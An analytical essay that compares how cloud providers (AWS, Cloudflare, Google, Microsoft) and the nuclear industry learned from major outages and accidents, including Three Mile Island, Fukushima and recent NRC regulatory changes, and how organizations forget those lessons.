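On the morning of February 28, 2017, an AWS engineer was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, the engineer followed an established procedure to remove a few servers but mistyped part of the command and removed many more. Some of these servers ran S3's index, which records where every stored object is. The index and a related system had to restart completely, which nobody had tried in the larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much in the meantime that the restart took until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the mistake. Other AWS services that relied on S3 also failed.

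AWS published the cause two days later, as King (2017) reported. It had already changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before any system fell below its minimum capacity. It also promised to check its other tools for similar safeguards and to speed up its work on dividing the index into cells. A cell is an independent copy of a service that handles only part of the work, so the other cells keep running if one fails.

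The outage of November 25, 2020, began when AWS added servers to Kinesis, its data-streaming service. Each server that received requests kept a separate thread, or small running task, for every other server in its group, so the addition pushed the number of threads on every server past an operating system limit. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) states that engineers needed more than four hours after the first alarms to confirm this cause. They then had to restart many thousands of servers at a few hundred an hour, and Kinesis took 17 hours to return to normal.

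The failure spread to services that seemed to depend little on Kinesis. The login service Cognito only sent it usage data, and AWS had designed Cognito to store that data locally during a short interruption. In a long interruption, a fault in the storage code made Cognito's servers stall. AWS's monitoring service also failed, and Lambda, which runs customers' programs, then ran short of memory because it could not deliver its monitoring data. AWS promised to use fewer, larger servers, add alarms for the number of threads, and speed up its work to divide the failed part of Kinesis into cells, which it had started before the outage.

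On December 7, 2021, an automatic process adding capacity to one AWS service set off a surge of connections. According to AWS (2021), the surge overwhelmed the equipment linking its main network to an internal one, which carried monitoring, authorization and other basic functions. As connections slowed, programs tried again and added to the congestion. They should have waited longer after each failed attempt, but a fault that had been in the code for years prevented this back-off. Engineers lost the monitoring data they needed to find the source of the congestion, and their tools for installing changes ran on the same internal network. The equipment took almost seven hours to recover. AWS switched off the process that had caused the surge, promised to correct the back-off within about two weeks, and said it was confident that the problem would not recur.

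The next outage on this scale started late on October 19, 2025, in the AWS database service DynamoDB. Other programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. One AWS program made lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program installed them. One copy fell far behind and installed an old list over a newer one. It had checked that its list was current before the delay but did not check again. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses, and the software could not correct the error by itself.

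Engineers restored the addresses in two hours and 37 minutes, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes almost 12 more hours of trouble. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and when it tried to reconnect to them all at once, the attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted the system's machines, but by then a backlog had built up in the network software, so new virtual machines started without a working connection. Automatic health checks also took healthy equipment out of service. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, were affected in other regions because a defect made it look up certain users through the Virginia region.

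AWS disabled the address software worldwide until it could fix the problem. It also promised to test recovery of the server management system and to accept less work when queues grow long. Load balancers share traffic among servers, and AWS promised to limit how much capacity one can lose when health checks fail.

### How customers lost contact with AWS

Customers also had trouble getting information or help from AWS during each of these outages. The public status page failed in both 2017 and 2020, each time because of a different dependency.

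| Outage | What failed | Why | AWS's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Updates on individual services, for two hours | The console for updating the page depended on S3 | Ran the console in several regions |
| November 2020 | The usual tool for updating the page | The tool used Cognito, which had failed because of Kinesis | Trained staff regularly on the backup tool |
| December 2021 | The status page for most of an hour, and new support requests for almost seven | Congestion disrupted the page's switch to a standby region, and the support system used the internal network | Promised a support system that runs in several regions at once |
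| October 2025 | New support requests, for almost three hours | The support system switched regions, but a system holding account data gave invalid answers and locked customers out | Corrected the fault that night |

After each outage, AWS dealt with the dependency that had just failed, and the next failure came through a different one. The backup tool worked in 2020, but staff were slow with it because they seldom used it. In 2025 the support system moved to another region as designed, but the account system returned wrong responses, and AWS had prepared only for it to return none.

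### A repair that passed its test

The division of Kinesis into cells got something close to a real test on July 30, 2024, when Kinesis failed again in Northern Virginia for almost seven hours. The failure stayed within one cell that only AWS's own services used, and the other cells in the region kept working, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*. Several other services that depended on that cell were still disrupted, but the damage was much smaller than in 2020.

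The trouble came from newer software for managing the cells, which required every server to send regular status messages listing each portion of data it was handling. The affected cell had an unusually large number of tiny data streams, and the software assigned too many of them to a few servers. Those servers' messages became so long that they delayed messages from other servers. The software then wrongly marked healthy servers as failed and moved their work elsewhere, and the number of moves overloaded another component. Similarly, before 1965, Ontario Hydro's modified relays were meant to contain failures but created a new way for one to start.

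AWS applied other lessons less widely. After the S3 outage in 2017, it limited how quickly one tool could remove servers and promised to audit its operators' other tools. The audit covered only tools that operators used, so it may never have extended to automatic health checks. In 2025, after automatic checks had removed too much capacity at once, AWS promised a similar limit for load balancers, although it had known for eight years that no tool should be able to remove a large part of a service quickly.

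### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries prolonged the 2021 outage, a problem AWS had already seen in DynamoDB in September 2015. In the 2015 outage, a brief network fault disrupted some of the storage servers, which then all requested their data assignments from a central directory. The responses had grown much longer in the preceding months as customers adopted a new feature, and the directory could not send so many before the requests timed out.

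The servers therefore retried their requests, which kept the directory overloaded and delayed its responses to servers that the original fault had not affected. Within 18 minutes, about 55 percent of customers' requests were failing. Engineers could not add capacity to the directory because it was too busy to process their commands. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, they paused requests to the directory almost three hours after the brief fault, and only then could they add capacity.

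A small example shows why such an overload does not clear by itself. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests per second and customers send 800. If a customer's program gets no answer within one second, it resends the request, up to twice. The service answers requests in the order they arrive and cannot detect when a program has stopped waiting.

Now the service stops for five seconds, during which it receives 4,000 new requests and 5,600 repeats. When it starts again, it has nearly ten seconds of work waiting. Every answer arrives too late, so every customer's program sends its request three times. The service receives 2,400 requests per second but can answer only 1,000, so the queue grows by 1,400 per second, and it would still grow if capacity were doubled to 2,000. Customers receive no useful answers, even though the original fault is over and true demand is still only 80 percent of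 capacity.

After one minute of this, about 94,000 requests are waiting. If engineers cut new requests to 300 per second, repeats raise the total to 900, so the queue shrinks by only 100 per second and takes more than a quarter of an hour to clear. If they block all new requests, the queue clears in about a minute and a half. Turning customers away is the equivalent of load shedding on a power grid, and operators may be just as reluctant to do it. A better precaution is to limit repeats in advance. If customers' programs limit repeats to 10 percent of their new requests, the service never receives more than 880 requests per second and recovers without help.

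Bronson and colleagues named such episodes metastable failures in 2021. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang and colleagues collected 22 of them from 11 organizations and found that retries sustained more than half. The paper also attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade to metastable failures. AWS said its server management system was in "congestive collapse" during its October 2025 outage, three years after the study.

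The DynamoDB outage of 2015 also had a slower cause. The directory's answers had grown longer, and nobody was closely monitoring their length. AWS promised to track such quantities in DynamoDB, but in Kinesis the number of threads outgrew a limit in 2020 and the length of status messages caused trouble in 2024. Such growth is hard to test for because a service can run well for years until it reaches a size that nobody has tried.

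### Changes that reach every machine at once

Several of the largest recent outages came from changes that bypassed a staged rollout. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike released its main program in stages, but it treated this update, which described new threats to look for, as data and sent it to everyone at once. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) explains that the update required 21 inputs and the software supplied only 20. Computers crashed when the software looked for the missing input. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

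Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 came from a new check in the program that authorizes requests. Google had released the check region by region, but this did not reveal the fault because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. Two weeks later, Google's systems copied a policy with blank fields to every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere. According to Google's incident report, engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. In the largest region, however, the restarting programs all read from the same database and overloaded it, so recovery there took almost three hours. Google's status page was also down, which delayed its first notice by about an hour. Several services at the internet company Cloudflare failed the same day, for up to two hours and 28 minutes by Cloudflare's count, because they used a storage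 system that relied partly on Google.

Cloudflare delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On November 18, 2025, it changed the permissions on a database that supplied a file for its bot-detection software. The database then returned duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that directs traffic and crashed it. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, as good practice requires, but it sent a new file to the whole network every five minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). At first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, coincidentally failed at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

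Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the main change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that delivers settings to every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an old programming error, and for 25 minutes requests failed for customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to add more emergency switches for disabling features, and the use of an existing one triggered the December failure. Cloudflare was also already reviewing the fast settings system because of the November outage. It believed the repairs it was planning would have helped prevent the second outage, but it had not finished them (Cloudflare 2025).

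Seventeen days is too short to expect a company to rebuild how it distributes settings, but Cloudflare had received a similar warning in July 2019, when it sent a faulty security rule to its whole network at once. It promised afterward to release such rules in stages. By 2025 it released new software in stages, but it still sent some other kinds of changes to its whole network immediately.

These fast channels survive because CrowdStrike and Cloudflare defend customers against attackers who constantly change their methods, and every hour of staged testing leaves some customers unprotected for longer. An exception for urgent changes is therefore sensible, but people have the least time to check those changes.

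### Cloudflare's promised repairs

Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a repair plan published later in December 2025, acknowledged that each outage had followed an instant worldwide change. Cloudflare gave the repairs priority over all other work. The three main aims were to release every settings change in stages, make software fail less severely, and keep staff from losing access to their own tools during an outage.

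One of the repairs caused the next significant outage. Cloudflare wanted to automate a risky manual procedure for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought with them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explained that the new task was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion. It left one value blank, so the system returned every block, and the task began deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, and customers waited up to six hours for full restoration.

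The task had worked through the address blocks gradually, so most customers were unaffected. The staged system that Cloudflare had promised played no part in this, because it was not yet in use for these addresses. The company then proposed a safeguard that would stop any process from withdrawing addresses too quickly or too widely. AWS had added much the same safeguard to its server removal tool nine years earlier and described it in its public S3 postmortem.

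In May 2026 Cloudflare said it had finished the work needed to prevent a repeat of the November and December outages. In most cases it now releases new settings gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause errors. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also created backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practiced using it in an April drill. It turned lessons from the outages into written programming rules, and an AI tool checks every code change against them. This is an unusually direct way to try to retain those lessons, because the check does not rely on anyone remembering the outages.

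All of this is the company's own account, and the repairs have been in place only a short time. Cloudflare had posted no report of another global outage by late October 2026. The *Cloudflare* (2026) page on the monitoring site outages.live recorded a partial failure of the company's customer dashboard on November 26 that did not affect the delivery of stored website files. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone six years without losing most of its core traffic, so a few months without a global outage are weak evidence that the repairs work. The number of faulty changes the new system has caught and reversed would be much better evidence, because customers may never notice a change that fails at an early stage.

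### The outages of 2026

Microsoft had the most widespread cloud outage of the year. On November 12 and 13, email, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for many users across 74 countries and territories, according to Downdetector figures in CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Microsoft's preliminary explanation, summarized in the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ*, was that a July patch had left a hidden fault in the gateway servers that receive users' connections. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved Teams traffic onto the gateways that Exchange email was using. Those gateways were already missing around 14 percent of their capacity, so each remaining server was carrying about 16 percent more traffic than it would have at full capacity.

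When some gateways failed, automatic controls sent their users to the remaining ones, and more than 80 percent of the gateways stopped responding in less than two hours. The failures cascaded just as they do when three power lines fail one after another. Khaleej Times reports that returning traffic made servers unresponsive again because it overwhelmed the process that sets up secure connections. Microsoft acknowledged that some of its early recovery measures had not worked as expected, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. The company ruled out a cyberattack or an AI system failure as the cause. Its detailed report was still pending in mid-November.

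On November 13 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide. A contractor replacing copper cable with optical fiber had put a new router into service in Arkansas, and data flooded the air traffic communication network. This failure, like Microsoft's, followed a routine upgrade. Three days later, a fault in a JPMorgan Chase data center delayed payments and account access.

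Several other outages began with problems in buildings and equipment, which staged software releases do little to prevent. In May, lightning disturbed the power supply to cooling systems at Microsoft's cloud in the western United States, causing a 22-hour disruption. On October 20, a power problem at a Google data center in London interrupted 38 services, including some that British banking apps relied on. Belson's *閉鎖、停電、紛争* describes drone strikes on two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March and damage to a third in Bahrain from a nearby attack. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

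### What larger collections of outages show

Individual postmortems make good case studies, but companies choose which outages to explain. To get a broader view, Gunawi and colleagues (2016) collected news reports and postmortems on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 for *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* The sources gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Upgrades were the most common known cause at 16 percent, followed by network failures and software bugs at 15 percent each. The researchers found that services with extensive backup equipment still failed because the systems for detecting a failure and switching to the backup were often faulty themselves, as they were at AWS in 2021 and 2025.

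*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) used internal records to examine 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. About 40 percent came from errors in code or settings, and the rest from infrastructure, deployment and dependencies on other services. Correcting only the faulty code after each incident would therefore leave the causes of most incidents in place. The sample covers one product at one company, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

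Vendors publish larger surveys, but their categories are hard to compare with these studies. Splunk, which sells monitoring and security software, attributes 43 percent of downtime to problems in networks and computing environments and about 30 percent to cybersecurity (Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). Public databases of postmortems are more transparent, but they lack whatever the company left out of its own account. For instance, one database's entry on the 2020 Kinesis outage, *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, condenses what AWS published.

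The number of large outages appears to be rising. The software vendor Control Plane counted 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare from January 2020 to November 10, 2026, according to Financial Express. Eighteen of these occurred in 2026, a yearly rate of about 21, compared with about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. Some of the increase may come from closer tracking of recent events. Control Plane also sells protection against outages, so it has little incentive to undercount them.

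### Are the repairs working after all?

Defenders of the industry can argue that exact repeats are rare. AWS has not reported another major outage from a mistyped removal command or from the Kinesis thread limit. This reflects real learning, and few of the power companies in earlier decades avoided repeat failures from trees or frozen sensing lines. It is also partly a result of how software works, because a corrected line of code stays corrected on every machine until somebody changes it, while weather or later maintenance work can damage insulation.

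They can also point out that usage has grown. AWS's list has eight postmortems for 2011 to 2015, five for 2016 to 2020 and five for 2021 to 2025. Its annual revenue rose from about $8 billion in 2015 to about $108 billion in 2024, so the number of major outages per dollar of revenue has fallen steeply. Reliability per change may also have improved. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases in one week for a single system, a rate of about 2,600 a year. If one in a thousand caused an outage, that system would fail two or three times a year.

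This reply has merit, but AWS decides which outages are serious enough for its list, and it had added none for 2026 by July, despite the drone strikes in March. Revenue is also a crude measure of use. The major outages have not become reliably shorter. They lasted about four hours in 2017, 17 in 2020, seven in 2021 and 14 and a half in 2025. A customer who lost service for all 14 and a half hours would still have had it for 99.8 percent of the year. That average is a poor measure of a mass outage, as was the electricity industry's 99.98 percent in the 1960s.

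Companies have mostly fixed the particular faults that their quick postmortems identified. They have done less about hidden dependencies, uncontrolled retries and changes deployed worldwide at once, because they have to find each of these in hundreds of separate systems before it causes a failure. Usually nobody outside a company can require it to do that search, and a customer who loses service may get only a credit on the bill.

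## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear power is the strongest candidate for learning that lasted, because American utilities created an organization to share lessons from each plant with all the others, and it still exists. They did this after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Until then, they had the same weakness as cloud companies, which repair their own faults after an outage but are free to ignore the lessons of other companies' outages. The evidence of lasting learning is good for everyday breakdowns but much thinner for rare disasters such as Fukushima in 2011.

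### The valve at Davis-Besse

In the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to drive the turbine. A relief valve opens if the pressure in the reactor gets too high, and should then close. If it sticks open, the reactor slowly loses the water that cools its fuel, which stays dangerously hot even after the reactor shuts down.

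On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, but a gauge showed the water level rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water toward it. The operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. The mistake had no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

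The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated. A senior engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody acted on the warning. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors before the 1979 accident, and the company had not told its customers. The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island found that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several such warnings.

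Thirteen months after the engineer's warning, on March 28, 1979, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, this time at nearly full power. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), written by the shift supervisor from Davis-Besse, defends the crew. Little radiation escaped, but the accident cost billions of dollars. Investigators had already found the cause at Davis-Besse, but the remedy had not reached Three Mile Island.

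### Inspectors from other plants

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. They had a strong reason to police one another, since an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

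INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to examine how each plant is run, and then rates the plant. It also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and circulates the lessons. In its part of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO explains that its most important event reports become standards for evaluating its members. After an event like the one at Davis-Besse, INPO could therefore notify every plant and later check whether each had responded.

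Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the plant evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The evaluations also affect insurance rates. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, which means the public cannot check how well INPO does its job.

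At the same time, the NRC required better training and control room redesigns, inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. The number of full-scale control room simulators at US utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by about two-thirds.

Davis-Besse provided an early test when it lost all its feedwater on June 9, 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a group that often criticizes the industry, reported an NRC estimate that the core could have been fully uncovered in 41 minutes without successful intervention. An operator made an error at the start and several pieces of equipment failed, but the crew restored the water in time. Better training is a plausible reason. The equipment lessons appear less complete, since NRC's *Issue 125*, a list of follow-up work from the event, still included relief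 valve reliability.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

An emergency shutdown, or scram, rapidly inserts rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains equipment and can lead to other failures, so frequent scrams are a warning sign even when each one ends safely. David and colleagues studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 US plants, all in service before 1976. Their counts give these approximate rates.

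| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of operation between outages | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Unplanned outages per year of operation | 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Unplanned outages starting with a scram, per year of operation | 7 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Share of the time that plants were running | 75% | 66% | 67% |

The rate of unplanned outages that began with a scram fell by almost two-thirds. But plants did not run for a larger share of the year, partly because the NRC kept several shut for years in the late 1980s. Availability rose later, and INPO put the median plant's capability factor, the share of its maximum output it could produce, above 93 percent at the end of 2024.

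David and colleagues also used a statistical model that allowed for differences such as the time since a plant's last refueling. They found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985 and was concentrated in the plants that had been worst before the accident. That pattern fits a program in which inspectors and fellow executives pressured the weakest members. Some of those plants may have been unlucky in the late 1970s and would have improved anyway, but that would not explain why the average for all 47 plants fell so far.

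Experience is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation, because crews and engineers learn how to run a plant as it ages. The model adjusted for a plant's first year of operation but not for slower learning after that. There is also no comparison group, because every utility joined INPO and answered to the NRC. The figures support the reforms as a whole but don't show which of them had the most effect.

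Deregulation of the electricity market is another possible explanation. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned more when their plants ran more. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the others and found that safety and output both improved after the sales. In a summary of the work, Hausman called the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare.

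Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a published comment. Even if her original result is right, it cannot explain the earlier decline in emergency shutdowns, because the median sale was in 2001, a decade after the period David and colleagues studied. New owners may well have contributed to the later rise in output.

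Scrams are also only an indirect measure of meltdown risk. The United States has had roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation since 1979 without another meltdown. The chance of such a record would be about 10 percent if the true risk were one meltdown in 2,000 reactor-years, and about 64 percent if it were one in 10,000. The record therefore makes a high risk unlikely, but it can't show whether the reforms reduced an already low risk to a very low one.

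INPO's own recent figures are mostly good. Scram rates reached record lows two years in a row, then rose in late 2023 and early 2024. The industry wants to halve the number of serious operating events from the 2021 level, but INPO says this is "proving to be challenging".

### What Japan knew before 2011

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modeled partly on INPO, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) recounts. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member. But the association's reviews at the time covered mainly how people operated a plant and gave little weight to whether its site was high enough above the sea.

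On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power supply. Its reactors shut down and its diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling, and their cores melted.

TEPCO had protected the Fukushima Daiichi plant against a tsunami of less than 6 meters. In 2002, a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. Using that assessment, TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 meters at the site. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked an engineering society to study them instead of ordering protective work. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator four days before the disaster.

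Nuclear plants had flooded before Fukushima. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dikes at the Blayais plant in France and flooded pumps and electrical equipment. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Madras. Both floods showed that water could disable several safety systems at once, even if each had a backup.

Nobody with authority forced TEPCO to act on its estimate. Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* describes court rulings that blamed collusion between the government and the company, and says regulators in effect let the plant police itself. Japan's Supreme Court took a different view of the state's liability in 2022, holding that the tsunami was so much larger than predicted that an order to prepare would probably not have prevented the accident. That reasoning is reasonable for a seawall built to the 2008 estimate, but less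 persuasive for watertight rooms or a generator on higher ground.

After the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the owner of the Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima Daiichi, raised the wall around the seawater pumps that cooled the plant's diesel generators. The work was almost finished when the tsunami struck in March 2011. Water entered through an unsealed section and disabled one of three generators, but the other two kept running, and the reactor cooled safely. The wave was much smaller than at Fukushima Daiichi, but it was high enough to flood all the pumps behind the old wall.

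### What the two countries installed

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and in 2013 issued new safety standards that applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, unlike the European rules for generators. Before restarting reactors, owners had to reassess earthquake and tsunami risks and add protection such as seawalls, watertight doors and extra power supplies. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building a backup control facility. Only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, compared with 54 in service before the Fukushima accident. The new standards were therefore expensive for Japan, partly because of lost electricity generation.

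In the United States, the NRC ordered every plant in March 2012 to prepare for the loss of all its normal and emergency power. Owners bought portable pumps, generators and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment, and stored more in two national depots. A second order required reliable gauges for the pools that hold used fuel. The NRC also told owners to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current data, as Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) explains. Power Magazine reported that 33 plants had to do detailed earthquake studies because their new estimates exceeded what the plants were designed for.

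The NRC's staff wanted a permanent rule that would also make owners protect the FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that part. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the equipment and the fuel pool gauges a general requirement, but owners have to protect them only against the older hazard estimates. For example, if a plant was designed for a 5-meter flood, pumps stored at 6 meters can satisfy the rule even if a new study predicts a 7-meter flood that would cover them.

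According to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, the majority argued that the NRC was already dealing with the new estimates plant by plant. It also argued that an internal instruction from 2015 was the wrong way to create a binding requirement. The NRC told its staff to keep deciding whether individual licenses needed changes. This approach can avoid expensive work at plants where a higher estimate makes little practical difference.

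Commissioner Stephen Burns, who voted against the change, said it would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) objected that the old estimates relied on obsolete information and methods. The critics have the better argument about the rule itself, because TEPCO's failure arose from having no duty to act on a worse estimate. American regulators did at least require the new estimates, review them and keep the power to order changes. The hardening remains in force, but no American plant has yet needed the equipment in an emergency like Fukushima's.

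### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. Many of the resulting rules were still proposals in autumn 2026. The FLEX requirement appears to have survived so far. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a detailed account of the main licensing proposal, lists no change to it.

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved inspection cuts that, together with earlier changes and others proposed for security, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing 25 years of improving performance and inspections that used many hours but found few problems. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions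 to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that the engineering inspections will merge into one annual visit.

An inspection can produce few findings because it is unnecessary or because plants behave well when they expect it. The NRC's figures are consistent with either explanation. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant safety findings that plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Burns, by then a former commissioner, thought reductions could be acceptable if the agency evaluated their effects carefully.

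The inspection most relevant to whether plants learn from their problems examines how well they find and correct them. The NRC kept this inspection but narrowed it to plants' corrective action programs and reduced it to once every three years. According to Obadina and Siwy, in *Inspection Procedure Changes*, the team will shrink from four people to two, and the inspection will average 35 hours a year per plant.

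The proposed licensing rules would also affect how regulators use new knowledge. In July the NRC proposed to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Its draft guidance would require the strongest protection against floods and earthquakes for equipment whose failure would do the most damage. Another proposal would change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants and how owners report defects and nonemergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Those reports matter because a minor event can reveal a serious weakness, as the 1977 event at Davis-Besse did.

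Supporters say many old requirements are expensive and add little safety. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) cites possible savings of up to $1.86 billion from the July proposal, and NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) also wants faster licensing but prefers narrow adjustments to sweeping change while the NRC awaits a surge of applications.

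Some changes could make lessons harder to retain. The NRC has said that its future regulations will expire within five years unless it extends them (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*). Regular review can remove obsolete rules, but a useful rule could also lapse through neglect. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety advisory committee in November 2026. Unless significant objections delay the change, the committee will lose its authority to recommend a new rule and to receive an answer within 90 days, starting in February 2027.

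The White House can now review reactor safety rules, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told CNN that the president's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". The NRC has also lost experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that interns and fellows would replace some of the most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

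Nieh has defended the inspection cuts partly by citing the industry's own safety culture, and he calls INPO's reviews far more intrusive than the NRC's. This argument is reasonable for existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO, but weaker for companies developing new reactors. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join within the year, and a third thought it was too early to commit. Membership is voluntary, and the NRC's reliance on INPO does not oblige these companies to join.

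## How organizations forget what disasters taught them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations examines every American nuclear plant, whether or not anything has gone wrong there. Few other industries have a similar body, and elsewhere organizations often forget the lessons of a disaster once it is no longer recent. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, calls for more research on this loss because organizations both learn from crises and forget what they learned.

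### How lessons wear away

In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who had been a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that organizations have no memory because only people remember, and people change jobs. Suppose a chemical plant has a fire and introduces a slow but careful procedure for isolating pumps before repairs. Ten years later, nobody on the site may have seen the fire. A new manager looking for savings finds an expensive step with no stated purpose and drops it, which is sensible given what the manager knows.

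Kletz proposed inexpensive remedies. He wanted companies to write the reason for each instruction next to it, and to keep old accident reports where operators would read them. He also advised engineers never to remove equipment or abandon a procedure until they knew why it was introduced.

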